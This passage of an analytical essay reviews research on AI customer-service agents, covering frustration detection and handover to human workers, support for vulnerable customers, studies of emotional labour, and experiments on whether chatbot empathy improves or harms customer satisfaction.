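To make the comparison fairer, the researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the customer's history and the worker's past performance. They also had a language model score the customer's first message for urgency and negative feeling, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severe). First messages averaged 1.73 in chats that later had an emotional escalation and 1.84 in chats with a technical escalation, so the customers who ended up angry had started out, if anything, slightly calmer. The main difference between these customers and their matches is that these customers became angry, and matching on the first message can't account for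 that.

If 954 chats in which a customer lost patience with a human worker were each matched to a chat that opened in the same way, the angry customers would surely give lower ratings and come back more often, even with no AI involved and no transfer. Some of the 0.928-point drop probably comes from customers' frustration rather than from being transferred, but the data can't show how much.

The figures also don't show that handing over frustrated customers made things worse. To judge that, an operator needs to know how the same customers would have fared if the agent had kept the chat, or if a person had joined three rounds earlier. Alibaba could find out by randomly giving half the chats a more sensitive alert. Escalations started by supervisors had better results, but this may be because supervisors chose the chats they thought they could rescue.

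The chats with no escalation are more revealing because selection should favor the agent there. None of these customers had set off the sentiment monitor or asked for something the agent couldn't do. They came back no more often than customers who had dealt with a person, yet they rated the service 0.858 points lower. When each group is weighted by its number of chats, they account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings, and the emotional escalations for less than a fifth. These proportions are rough because only about one customer in six left a rating, but most of the lost satisfaction seems to have been among people who never set off the monitor. Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked the way the agent communicated.

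An example chat in the paper shows what an earlier signal might look like. A customer had paid 653 for an item but received a refund of only 598. The agent apologised, then said the refund had gone through without a problem. The customer asked again where the money was, but the model that scored the chat for negative feeling rated no message above 2 out of 5. A human worker eventually found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. A rule that compared the two amounts, or flagged a customer asking about the same money twice, could have caught the error without measuring mood.

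### Better answers for everyone

If frustration comes from bad service, a company could improve its answers instead of trying to detect frustration. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) tested something close to this with 138 human chat workers at an American meal delivery company. During 2021, the company gave them software that suggested replies, on start dates it assigned at random. The analysis covers 256,934 chats.

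According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, workers replied 22% faster when software gave them suggestions. The sentiment score of customers' last messages was about 0.45 points higher, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The gain was larger in chats that had started badly, even though the workers got suggestions for every customer and no alert singled out the upset ones.

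The suggestions followed a standard pattern, described in Zhang and Narayandas's *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*: an offer to help, an apology, a phrase that validates the customer's feelings, and thanks. Workers with the software wrote more empathetic messages, which were associated with better sentiment at the end of the chat. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a quicker, more useful answer from the effect of a kinder one. It does show that customers' mood can improve without a system for identifying frustrated customers.

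Savchuk (2023) reports a similar result from another large study. Nearly 5,200 support workers at a Fortune 500 software firm received a generative AI assistant in stages, and their customers were happier as a result.

Better answers are of limited help with repeat complaints. In these chats, the meal company's software made replies more informative but no more likely to contain a solution. The estimated gain in sentiment was about 0.26 points for repeat complaints, though this estimate is imprecise, and 0.41 for customers who wanted to cancel a subscription. One customer kept receiving the wrong delivery, and the software helped trace the errors to a new fulfilment centre. When the worker offered credits, the customer replied that this was "not a solution" and asked what the company planned to do about the cause. Escalation would have helped this customer only if it had reached someone who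 could fix the problem at the fulfilment centre.

In the same experiment, the meal company's customers first reached a chatbot. When the bot had failed to understand them, a very fast reply from the human worker who took over made them suspect they were still talking to the bot. Slower replies improved sentiment in these cases. A company could add a delay, but it makes more sense to tell customers that a person has taken over, which also avoids making annoyed customers wait unnecessarily.

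### An emotion display for human workers

Emotion recognition could also help after the handover, by telling the human worker how the customer feels. Henkel, Bromuri and colleagues tested this for four weeks at the call centres of two Dutch pension funds (*Half human, half machine*, 2020). Forty employees took 2,459 calls. Half of the employees worked at desks with software that analysed the customer's voice every three seconds and showed the result as one of seven emoticons (anger, fear, happiness, surprise, disgust, sadness or neutral). The software gave no advice about what to do.

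The software found an average of 67% of the instances of each emotion that experienced call-centre staff had labelled, and 67% of its labels matched theirs.

Employees with the display reported trying harder to change customers' emotions (4.87 on a seven-point scale, against 3.19 without it) and succeeding more often (5.12 against 3.89). They also reported slightly more stress (1.58 against 1.42) and felt no better or worse overall. Among calls that began with a negative emotion, 8.4% seem to have ended with one when employees had the display, compared with 18.1% when they didn't. The paper doesn't state explicitly that these percentages cover only those calls, but its totals for all calls don't fit any other reading.

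This is only weak support for the fourth premise because it relies on employees' own reports. After each call, the employee filled in a short questionnaire about the customer's emotion at the start and at the end. Nobody asked the customer, and the study didn't record whether the call had solved the problem. An employee who had watched a sad emoticon turn into a happy one could easily have written down what the screen had shown, which Henkel and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out. Employees could also tell from the emoticons that management wanted them to work on emotions, so they may have reported more effort for that reason alone.

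The call-centre manager assigned employees to the two groups at random, but employees who disliked such software could choose not to take part. At most, the study shows that a display makes willing employees pay more attention to customers' feelings, and it is only weak evidence that customers are better off.

### Customers in difficulty

Detection is more useful when someone is in trouble and doesn't ask for help. A bank that misses signs of a debt crisis can do far more damage than a shop that misses annoyance about a late parcel. Under its Consumer Duty rules, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects financial firms to deliver good outcomes for vulnerable customers. The FCA considers people vulnerable if their health, life events, limited ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock, or poor financial or digital literacy leave them more exposed to harm.

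A sentiment score is a poor way to find vulnerable people because someone's tone may not reflect their situation. A recently widowed man may write calm messages about closing an account, while a customer who rages about a £12 fee may be in no difficulty. The better examples of detection rely on what customers disclose.

The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) reviews how firms check whether their customers are getting good results. CMS's *FCA Review*, a law firm's summary, describes one firm that introduced in-app chat with AI routing and a chatbot that used keywords to spot possible vulnerability. The firm's average time to a first response fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and its time to resolve a query fell from four days to under three hours. These large gains reflect the new chat channel and its routing as a whole, and any firm that replaced a 22-hour wait with live chat would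 expect something similar.

*What connects broccoli, AI and good practice* (Stevens, 2026) describes a more detailed case from the charity Money and Mental Health, which sent a mystery shopper to a bank's in-app chat. The shopper said they were struggling with a mental health problem that was affecting their spending, and within about a minute the chatbot passed them to a human adviser. The adviser asked open questions and suggested a specialist team. When the shopper said they weren't comfortable using the phone, the adviser transferred them to that team within the chat. The specialist checked for immediate financial harm and talked through ways to control spending, and the shopper never had to repeat their story.

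This was a single test at a bank the charity had worked with for years, so it shows that a good outcome is possible but is little evidence of how such conversations usually go. The chatbot also played a modest part, since it only had to recognise a problem the shopper had stated plainly and know where to send the conversation. Most of what went well depended on the two people who took over, and on the bank having a specialist team and letting staff adapt the process.

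Many firms have focused on detecting vulnerable customers. Tuahene (2026), in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*, reports that when the regulator asked firms how they had adapted products and services for these customers, many described their procedures for identifying them. Identifying someone who can't pay this month's bill doesn't help them unless the firm also changes the service they get.

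### Asking instead of inferring

A company can also ask customers what they need, but many won't say. The FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025) found that only four in ten vulnerable customers had told a financial firm about their needs. Among those who had, 74% said staff asked the right questions and 58% said the firm took action to provide the support they needed. These customers may differ from those who kept quiet, so the figures don't show that disclosure would work as well for everyone.

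Firms are partly responsible for customers' silence. *Vulnerable customers fear talking to financial providers* (Browne, 2025) reports that only 19% felt their provider had encouraged them to disclose. Encouragement would help some of the rest, such as the 19% of reluctant customers who didn't know that a firm could help (Mortgage Solutions, *Less than half of vulnerable customers disclose to financial services firms*, 2025). A friendly prompt may not overcome other reasons for reluctance: 37% were embarrassed, 24% didn't want different treatment and 23% feared a worse deal.

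Supporters of inference can argue that a careful system might help embarrassed customers without making them explain themselves. But the other two reasons count against it. A system that infers the problem overrides the choice of a customer who kept quiet to avoid different treatment. If it then changes the terms on offer, it confirms the fear of a worse deal. An agent can respect both groups by asking everyone who misses a payment the same question: "We can give you more time to pay, or put you through to someone who deals with this. Would either help?" Customers can then accept help without disclosing a problem, and the software doesn't have to guess who has one.

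For ordinary complaints, the simplest alternative to a frustration detector is a visible way to reach a person at every point in the chat. It works equally well for customers who write long angry paragraphs and for those who type "no". Customers also have no reason to exaggerate their anger, as they would if anger triggered the handoff. After each attempted fix, the agent can also ask something like "Has that sorted it out, or would you like a person?"

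The drawback of offering a button for a person is cost. On Taobao, the agent finished 35% of its matched chats without human help, and given the ratings those customers left, quite a few might have pressed the button. The company would then need more staff, or customers would wait longer. A detector mostly hides that cost, by keeping dissatisfied customers with the agent until their wording becomes negative enough to trigger a handoff.

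None of these studies compared a frustration alert with a button or a question, so the fifth premise is still untested. An alert would probably add most by triggering the same offer for people who overlook the button or don't realise that a person could do more than the agent. It is a reasonable last backup to rules based on facts, such as a failed refund, two answers that didn't help or a second contact about the same problem. Those rules would have caught the double-charged customer's case on Wednesday.

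A handover also has to reach someone with the time and authority to act on it. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers who only supervised agents might step in sooner, but these workers would spend their days with customers the software had already failed to help, and could burn out. Under Taobao's mixed arrangement, by contrast, workers who had the agent's help received ratings 0.091 points higher on the chats they handled entirely themselves, probably because they could give those customers more attention.

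## What research on emotional labour shows about scripted feeling

Researchers call an employer's rule about which emotions a worker must show or hide a display rule. An operator that instructs its AI agent to be "warm, patient and apologetic" has written a display rule for software. Four decades of research describe how such rules affect human workers and how customers respond to the emotions those workers show.

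### Feeling as part of the product

In *The Managed Heart*, the sociologist Hochschild (1983) describes a pilot at Delta Airlines telling trainee flight attendants that their smile was their "biggest asset". She compares their work with that of a boy in a nineteenth-century wallpaper factory, who could hate wallpaper and still make it well. A flight attendant who visibly hates passengers does part of the job badly, because the manner of the service is part of what the airline sells.

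Hochschild calls this work emotional labour, which means managing one's feelings, for a wage, to produce a display that puts someone else in the right state of mind. The display needn't be friendly. Hochschild also studied bill collectors, whose job can require them to inspire fear, and Fang, Chang and colleagues have since studied AI in loan collection (*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*). Hochschild estimated that about a third of American workers, and half of working women, had jobs that required substantial emotional labour.

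Workers can meet a display rule through surface acting or deep acting. Suppose a support worker near the end of a shift reads the double-charged customer's "This is the third time I have explained it" and feels irritated. In surface acting, he stays irritated but types a kind apology. In deep acting, he tries to change the feeling, perhaps by picturing her checking her bank balance before the rent is due, until he is sorry. Under the airline guidelines in Hochschild's book, flight attendants were to try deep acting first, by imagining a reason that would excuse a rude passenger. If that failed, they could think "I can escape", and as a last resort they could chew ice.

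Hochschild was most concerned about estrangement. Just as the boy's employer controlled how his arm moved, an airline controls how its attendants smile, which may leave them unsure whether the smiles are their own. Attendants often spoke of their smiles as being on them but not of them. One, in her first year at World Airways, came home from long trips exhausted but unable to stop giggling and chattering. Scambler, in *Sociological Theorists*, notes that deep acting troubled Hochschild more than surface acting, presumably because it gives the employer influence over what workers feel as well as what they show.

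Hochschild picked Delta because it made unusually heavy demands. It emphasised service more than its rivals did, and its flight attendants had no union. Her book is therefore better evidence of how far an employer can go than of what a typical service job is like. Hochschild does not condemn emotional labour as such, since no customer wants a surly bank clerk. Her moral objection is to how the benefits and burdens of the work are distributed.

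### What acting costs and what it buys

Psychologists later measured both kinds of acting with questionnaires and mostly linked more problems to surface acting, whereas Hochschild was more concerned about deep acting. In *When "the show must go on"*, Grandey (2003) asked coworkers to rate how well employees conveyed the emotions their jobs called for. Employees who did more surface acting got lower ratings and reported more stress, while those who did more deep acting got higher ratings without reporting more stress.

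*On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011) combined 95 studies. Surface acting, and the gap between felt and required emotion that prompts it, correlated with signs of poor well-being at 0.39 to 0.48. These correlations are fairly strong for survey research and correspond to 15% to 23% of the variation. Correlations with job attitudes, such as job satisfaction, ran from −0.24 to −0.40. Deep acting had only weak links with well-being, but it correlated at 0.18 with workers' emotional performance and at 0.37 with customer satisfaction.

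The Association for Psychological Science's *What 'Service With a Smile' Means for Employee Well-Being* adds that people who surface act more often are more likely to quit, sleep badly and have trouble controlling their drinking. Correlations like these don't show what causes what. A worker who is already exhausted may fake sympathy because she no longer has the energy to feel it, and bad customers could cause both the faking and the exhaustion.

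Results also vary between workplaces and cultures. *A study on the structural relationship between emotional labor, job burnout, and turnover intention among office workers in Korea* cites research in which surface acting protected workers, because they put less energy into apologies they didn't feel. It also cites a comparison in which display rules were linked to burnout through surface acting in North American samples, while the pattern differed in Asian samples. The average across studies is therefore a poor guide to how faking emotions affects any one worker.

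Estrangement from one's own feelings, which Hochschild feared deep acting would cause, is harder to measure than exhaustion. In her 1999 doctoral thesis, *The effects of emotional labor*, Grandey measured estrangement and found that surface acting predicted it even after controlling for deep acting. That is evidence against Hochschild's emphasis on deep acting. But a worker who has talked herself into liking every passenger may not notice any estrangement to report, so a questionnaire can't settle whether Hochschild was right.

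Two studies from 2006 tested whether customers catch a worker's mood, which psychologists call emotional contagion. In *Are All Smiles Created Equal?*, Hennig-Thurau and colleagues put 223 consumers through a simulated service encounter with actors as the employees. The actors smiled either a lot or a little, and used either surface or deep acting. Extra smiling didn't change the customers' mood, but authentic displays did.

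In *Service with a smile and encounter satisfaction* (Barger and Grandey, 2006), coders watched real encounters and recorded how strongly employees and customers smiled at three points, and 173 customers filled in a survey afterwards. Customers copied the smiles, and they were more satisfied when employees smiled more. Their higher opinion of the service explained this satisfaction, rather than their mood. The two studies differ on how much the customer's mood matters, but neither suggests that a company can raise satisfaction just by displaying more cheerfulness. Customers seem to treat a smile as evidence about the person or the service behind it.

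### When the company writes the words

A script goes further than a display rule because it tells workers what to say. Leidner's *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993), the classic fieldwork on scripts, compares counter workers at McDonald's with Combined Insurance agents, who sold policies in people's homes. The McDonald's script was short, and most customers already knew their part in it. The insurance agents had a harder job because they often visited people who had not asked them to come, so the company taught them a word-for-word pitch, with gestures and jokes, and tried to train their outlook on life.

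Some workers found it demeaning to have so little say in how they talked, but Leidner also found that scripts were useful to the people who had to recite them. The insurance agents valued the pitch because it gave them control over a conversation that the other person often wanted to end. Counter workers could treat a customer's rudeness as aimed at the role rather than at them personally. A script also limits how much of themselves workers have to offer. The routine made service predictable for customers, though they could feel processed by it.

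How much a script protects workers depends on what the company designed it to do. An account in *Social Policy* describes Kintzer, a call-centre worker whose electronic scripts were designed to sell customers extra products. The script gave her lines to say but no way to slow down. An automatic system sent her calls without a break, and she often entered one customer's order while taking the next customer's call.

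Text chat changes how service workers perform emotion. For *Digital Emotional Labor* (2025), Cheshin, Glikson and colleagues observed service centres and interviewed workers and managers. Emotions were still central to the work, but workers felt them less strongly. They could paste in prewritten messages and revise replies before sending them, which made expressing emotion more a matter of thinking than of feeling. A worker can send "I completely understand how frustrating this must be" while scowling, because the customer can't see them. The researchers call one result "robotic acting", and suggest that surface and deep acting may not fully describe it.

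The study is qualitative, so it can't show how common robotic acting is or whether it tires people less than faking a smile. It does weaken the idea that AI agents replace heartfelt human sympathy, since in many chats the agent replaces a person who was choosing an apology from a menu.

### What a machine takes over

An AI agent has a display rule in its instructions, and often a script. The operator wants the emotional display it produces to affect the customer's state of mind. This fits most of Hochschild's definition of emotional labour, but the agent earns no wage, and people disagree about whether a language model has any feelings to manage.

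If an AI agent has no feelings, it isn't acting in either of Hochschild's senses, because surface and deep acting differ in whether the display matches what the actor feels. This is true whether its warm tone comes from an instruction or from its training. If language models do have something like feelings, the question of harm comes back, but the correlations of 0.39 to 0.48 wouldn't show how large any harm was, since they come from people, who have bodies and families and need sleep.

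Assuming the agent feels nothing, automation could benefit workers, because angry customers can't exhaust software. In the preface to the 2012 edition, Hochschild includes complaints clerks among the "toxin handlers" whose jobs expose them to other people's frustration, despair and rage. An agent that dealt with angry customers could spare staff some of a company's most damaging work. Whether it does depends on which conversations it finishes and which it passes on to them.

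### Who gets the angry customers

In an interview for *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies call-centre work at McMaster University, argues that AI agents handle the easy cases and leave the hard ones to human workers. He says companies push customers towards chatbots and make it harder to reach a person, so customers arrive angrier and with more complicated problems. He reports that many of these workers are on medication and that more are taking stress leave, but gives no figures for either.

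The trade news site Outsource Accelerator describes the same change from the managers' side. Easy calls used to let workers recover between difficult ones, but some teams now face what a Deloitte consultant calls "edge case after edge case after edge case". The site also cites Gartner research in which 60% of workers did not want to take on more complex tasks.

People can disagree about whether automation helps because it can reduce the number of angry customers workers deal with while making them a larger share of the work. Suppose ten workers handle 1,000 contacts a week, 150 of them from angry customers. The company introduces an agent that finishes 600 contacts, including 30 of the angry ones. The workers are left with 400 contacts, 120 of them from angry customers.

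| | Contacts per worker | Angry customers per worker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before, ten workers | 100 | 15 |
| After, ten workers | 40 | 12 |
| After, four workers | 100 | 30 |

The agent has reduced the total anger that workers face. If the company keeps all ten workers, each meets slightly fewer angry customers and has more time for them. If it keeps four, each meets twice as many as before, even on the generous assumptions that hard contacts take no longer than easy ones and that the agent made nobody angrier.

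Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders and found that 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to do so by early 2027, while 85% were widening the duties of their human workers. The "higher-value tasks" given to these workers may well be the hard cases that 60% of workers would rather not have.

The best evidence that AI can make service work more pleasant comes from a Fortune 500 software firm that gave its support workers an AI assistant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that workers with the assistant were more likely to stay in the job. The 2025 version reports that customers were also more polite to these workers and asked for a manager less often. Rude customers are one of the main reasons workers have to fake their feelings, so the assistant probably reduced emotional labour as well as improving service.

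These results don't contradict O'Brady's account, because the assistant only suggested replies to workers, who still talked to the customers, whereas an AI agent handles some customers itself and leaves the rest to workers. Operators therefore can't use the politeness seen with the assistant as evidence about AI agents. In the Taobao experiment, which is the closest test of AI agents' effect on workers, workers put less effort into chats that reached them after the customer had become frustrated.

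Working alongside machines may also change how people perform emotional labour. In *Rethinking emotional labour in hospitality* (2026), a study of 410 hotel employees, those who worked more with service robots did less surface acting and more deep acting. Employees who had more contact with guests also did more deep acting, but when they dealt with robots and guests at the same time, that link was weaker and surface acting increased. A worker who supervises an AI agent while soothing a customer it has annoyed is in a similar position, although hotel robots are very different from refund software.

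Workers who keep their jobs could also be harmed, even if their calls get no harder. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which work loses some of its meaning once people know that a machine could do it. If wages adjust fully, employers make up for the loss with higher pay, but if wages adjust only partly, workers bear some of it. This is theory rather than measurement, but it could apply here because many employees take pride in comforting people.

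The evidence that AI agents leave workers worse off is therefore suggestive but rather thin. None of these sources counted angry calls per worker before and after a company introduced an agent, though any company with call records could do so. *Artificial intelligence and work design* (Jooss, Solnet and colleagues) compares research from five service sectors and concludes that the effects of AI on frontline jobs vary with the sector and the technology. It also stresses that managers choose how to design the work. A manager could give workers a break after bad calls, deliberately send them some easy contacts, or give them the authority to fix what the agent couldn't.

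Monitoring adds to the strain of difficult calls. O'Brady describes managers using AI transcripts to find every mistake made by someone they want to dismiss. A worker who gets only difficult customers will make more mistakes, and sound less cheerful, than one who gets a normal mix. O'Brady's team examined cases in Germany and Italy where companies may monitor teams but not individuals, which at least stops managers from blaming one worker for the calls the software sent her.

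### Sincerity without a person

Airlines in the 1980s advertised spontaneous warmth, and one promised in a jingle that its attendants' smiles were "not just painted on". Hochschild argued that this made the warmth harder to believe, because passengers knew the company had trained and paid for it. Customers have the same reason to doubt an AI agent's kindness, since they can guess that somebody instructed it to be kind.

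Customers may discount scripted feeling more when it comes from a machine. They can learn something from a human worker's smile because people can't always fake one well, and because a worker who bothers to be pleasant may also bother to solve the problem. A language model can produce an excellent apology with no extra effort, whether or not it then issues the refund. If Barger and Grandey are right that customers read a smile as a sign of good service, customers who learn that the agent apologises to everyone should stop reading its apologies that way.

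Human workers now have to deal with that suspicion too. Cheshin and colleagues found that chat workers had taken on a new task, persuading customers that they are people and not chatbots, which the researchers call "rehumanization". Prewritten messages save workers effort but also make them sound like software. If a company gives its agent and its staff the same stock phrases of sympathy, workers who take over from the agent will find it harder to convince customers that they are human.

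Customers need sincerity more in some settings than in others, and this may affect which jobs companies automate. *Constructing Replaceability* (2026) asks why the same AI technology replaces identical emotional labour in one context but not in another. It rejects the usual explanations, which are the nature of the task and the capability of the technology, and its subtitle refers instead to "authenticity regimes". The phrase suggests that replacement depends on whether people in a given setting expect the feeling to be real.

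That would fit the examples in Hochschild's book. "Sorry for the delay" is a courtesy, and few people at a ticket desk wonder whether the clerk means it. A funeral director might use equally standard words to make a bereaved family feel understood, but the family would mind discovering that the director had not understood them. Companies handle both kinds of conversation through the same channels. The phone company's agent may apologise for a double charge and then close the account of a customer's late husband, following the same instruction to "be warm and patient" in both conversations.

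## Whether a machine should express empathy

The phone company's agent has found the second March payment and is about to answer the customer who wrote on Friday. It could begin with "You were charged twice and have explained this three times", "This is frustrating", or "I share your frustration". Chatbot researchers tend to count all three as empathy, but the sentences claim different things, and an AI agent can't honestly say all of them.

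### What each sentence claims

An agent that tells a customer "You were charged twice and have explained this three times" is stating facts it can check against the payment record and the two earlier contacts. Whether those facts are true doesn't depend on whether the agent has feelings. The statement is dishonest only if the agent makes it before checking. If the agent has checked, it is also letting the customer know that she won't have to explain the problem a fourth time, which she wants to hear.

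"This is frustrating" can describe the situation or the customer's feelings. It is safe to say that paying twice and explaining three times would frustrate most people, but saying that she is frustrated is an emotion inference and may be wrong. Labat and colleagues' annotators often made such inferences incorrectly, and this customer may be more frightened about the rent than frustrated. "You must be furious" is riskier still, because she can only take it as a claim about her feelings. "That would frustrate anyone" is safer because it describes the situation.

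Rohden and Espartel, in *Emotional artificial intelligence*, use the standard distinction between cognitive empathy, taking another person's perspective and understanding their emotions, and affective empathy, sharing those emotions. A language model can do something that at least resembles cognitive empathy, since it can work out that losing money two days before the rent is due is alarming. But an agent that says "I share your frustration" claims to feel the customer's frustration itself, which is affective empathy.

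An agent's claim to feel empathy is false if the agent feels nothing. Even if nobody knows whether language models have anything like feelings, the claim is unfounded, because the agent would produce the same sentence whatever was happening inside the model. Similarly, a colleague who says "I've read your report" without knowing whether he has read it is being dishonest, even if he has.

Two common phrases are harder to classify because each has two meanings. "I understand" can mean "I have grasped the problem", which the agent can prove by stating the problem correctly, or "I know how this feels", which it can't prove. "I'm sorry" can express regret or admit fault on someone's behalf. When a company apologises in a letter, nobody supposes that the company feels remorse, and an agent can give the same kind of apology by saying "We're sorry that we charged you twice." This is honest if the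 company did charge the customer twice and intends to correct the error.

### The case for a caring machine

In *Can Companies Create a Machine That Feels and Cares?*, marketing professors Huang and Rust make the most ambitious case for emotional AI in customer service. They describe four stages: the AI recognises the customer's emotion, responds with empathy, helps the customer manage the emotion, and establishes an emotional connection. With the double-charged customer, the AI would recognise that she is upset, acknowledge the reason, suggest something that might calm her, perhaps a firm date for the refund, and leave her feeling that the company cares about her. Huang and Rust argue that customers with such a connection stay loyal and bring in steady profits.

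Huang and Rust also describe problems at each stage. Recognition is less accurate when customers are vague or dishonest about how they feel. The model's responses can be inappropriate because it lacks common sense, and its advice on managing emotions tends to be generic. They think the machine needs enough self-awareness to tell its own perspective apart from the customer's and the company's before it can connect emotionally.

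An agent doesn't have to go through every stage. If it understands why a double charge is upsetting and gives a date for the refund, it has done what this customer needs without forming an emotional connection, which mostly benefits the company. Huang and Rust want the machine aligned with both the company's strategic goals and the customer's intentions, but these conflict when a customer wants to cancel. They surveyed 305 American chief marketing and customer officers about the problems and benefits of AI in customer care, so the results show what executives hope to get from a caring machine, not whether customers want one.

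The case for empathy can be ethical as well as commercial. Yeung (2024) argues in *Technology and Interpersonal Communication Ethics* that service chatbots need empathy as a communication skill for ethical reasons. This is plausible if empathy means attending to the customer's situation, because a company that replaces its staff with software shouldn't treat people more coldly as a result. It is much less plausible as a reason for software to say that it shares the customer's feelings.

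### What changes when people know the source

People often like sympathy written by AI. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked 556 participants to compare replies to people who had described personal experiences. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than the human replies, which in one comparison came from trained crisis workers. They still preferred the AI's replies when they knew which ones came from AI.

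*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies about their own emotional situations, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when the label named a person. They valued replies labelled as human less if they suspected that the person had used AI.

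The results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared AI replies with human ones, and the AI replies were rated higher. Rubin and colleagues used only AI-written replies and varied whether they were labeled as human or AI, to measure the effect of the label. A fluent AI reply can be rated above an average human one and still be rated lower than if people thought a human had written it. It probably also matters that participants in the first study were judging sympathy for somebody else, while those in the second were receiving it.

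*The AI Empathy Choice Paradox* found, in four studies with 691 participants, that people preferred to receive empathy from a human even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. *Why your brain doesnt trust robot hugs* (2026), a blog post on the work of the psychologist Anat Perry, argues that this preference is reasonable because sympathy from a person, unlike sympathy from a machine, shows you where you stand in that person's social world. In customer service, the equivalent might be learning that someone at the company thinks your problem deserves their time.

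Most of this research concerns personal troubles, so it may overstate how much customers care whether a person or a machine sympathises with them about a bill. It still matters for companies that ask their staff, or another language model, to grade transcripts for empathy, because customers may be less impressed than graders who weren't part of the conversation.

Rubin and colleagues also found that the gap between the labels came mainly from replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care. This suggests that labelling a reply as coming from an AI weakens a claim to feel something, such as "I share your frustration", much more than a statement of fact, such as "You were charged twice".

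### Experiments in which emotion backfired

In the best-known experiments on emotion in service chatbots, *Bots with Feelings* (2023), Han, Yin and Zhang compared neutral agents with cheerful ones, which used words such as "delighted" and "happy" and more exclamation marks. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* describes the three studies. In one, 155 participants sought help with an item missing from an order, and the researchers varied the agent's tone and whether participants believed it was a person or a bot. Cheerfulness improved ratings of the agent when participants believed it was a person, but made no difference when they believed it was a bot.

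In another study, 88 participants imagined returning a textbook to a cheerful or a neutral bot. The cheerful bot tended to please those who wanted a friendly relationship with a service agent (a communal orientation) and annoy those who wanted only a transaction (an exchange orientation).

Eighty-eight people is a small sample to divide by both tone and orientation. Participants also reported their orientation after the chat, so an irritating bot could have made some of them feel more transactional. The last study, with 177 undergraduates, looked for the reason and found that people don't expect machines to have emotions and can react badly when a bot displays them. All the experiments date from 2019 to 2020, according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*. Most customers had not yet talked to a fluent language model then.

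*Blame the Bot* (Crolic et al., 2022) combines chat records from an international telecommunications company with four experiments. Customers who arrived angry were less satisfied when the chatbot was more humanlike. They also had a lower opinion of the company and less intention to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry didn't show this effect. The humanlike features were things such as a name and an avatar, so the study is only indirect evidence about sympathetic wording. But it does suggest that a friendly name and face are a poor fit for a complaints bot, because its users are more likely to be angry.

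*Bots with Empathy* (Han, Yin and Zhang, *MIS Quarterly*, 2026) reports three experiments on chatbots that express empathy. According to the University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026), the chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions after something had gone wrong. Customers judged the empathetic bots less competent and gave lower ratings for service quality and satisfaction. Empathy from a human agent still worked. The university's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so operators can't use it to estimate how much a sympathetic sentence might lower satisfaction. One experiment used a live chatbot built on a language model, so the problem isn't limited to clumsy, scripted bots.

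### Three explanations for the backlash

Han, Yin and Zhang attribute the 2026 result to psychological reactance, which *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) describes as a perceived threat to freedom. That paper studies chatbots that try to change people's habits, where the threat is easy to see because people dislike being ordered to exercise. A refund agent gives no such orders, but it may threaten the customer's control over what the conversation is about. She wrote to get her money back, and the agent tells her it has been assessing her mood. She then resists by thinking less of the agent. University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* quotes Yin as saying that such empathy can feel intrusive.

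The 2023 experiments suggest a different mechanism, which Han, Yin and Zhang call expectation–disconfirmation. Customers assume that machines can't feel, so a bot that acts delighted violates their expectations, even if they don't feel watched or threatened. The same paper describes an opposing effect, emotional contagion. The two can cancel out, which would explain why cheerfulness made no difference to ratings of the bot in the missing-item study.

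Crolic and colleagues also blame violated expectations, but the expectations are about competence. Customers expect a humanlike bot to have humanlike ability, so its failure disappoints them more, and angry customers are less forgiving of it.

The explanations have different implications for the three sentences. These are inferences from the theories, since the experiments didn't test the sentences separately.

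| What puts the customer off | "You were charged twice..." | "This is frustrating" | "I share your frustration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software commenting on her mood (reactance) | Little harm | Harm | Harm |
| A machine claiming feelings | Little harm | Little harm | Harm |
| Expecting more skill than the agent has | Little harm | Some harm if the problem remains | Harm if the problem remains |

The middle column depends on what customers object to. If reactance is the main problem, an agent should avoid naming feelings at all, but "This is frustrating" is harmless if customers mostly object to machines that claim feelings. The bots in the 2026 experiments both acknowledged emotions and mirrored them, so the results can't show which explanation is right. Any company with a busy chat channel could test this by assigning the three openings at random and comparing satisfaction and repeat contact.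 Until somebody does, acknowledging the facts would be a sensible default because it does well in every row.

### When empathy helps

In other experiments, empathy helped. Rohden and Espartel ran three studies with 643 participants, who saw empathic chatbots as warmer and more competent and were more satisfied with them. In one of the studies, 108 Portuguese consumers recruited through social media imagined tracking a parcel. The neutral bot wrote "Type the number of your parcel", and the empathic one added "I hope to help you find your package" before it. The added sentence is ordinary friendliness, offered before anything has gone wrong, and it gives no cause for reactance because it doesn't mention the customer's feelings.

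The effect of empathy seems to depend a good deal on who is to blame. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment by Li and Shih in which more than 1,200 people recounted an incident that had angered them at work. Those who talked to an empathetic chatbot reported less anger than those whose chatbot didn't acknowledge their emotions. The empathetic chatbot did about as well as a human expert who stuck to the facts, though an empathetic human did best. But the chatbot had no part in the incident. When a company has charged a customer twice, its agent speaks for the organisation at fault, and its sympathy can sound like evasion.

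An earlier paper, *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022), supports this reading. When customers were upset about a product or service they had bought, an empathetic chatbot seemed warmer and got better ratings, but if they were upset because the chatbot itself had failed, empathy made it seem less competent and lowered its ratings. The paper calls its evidence suggestive, but the pattern makes sense, because a chatbot that apologizes for repeated misunderstandings also reminds the customer of them.

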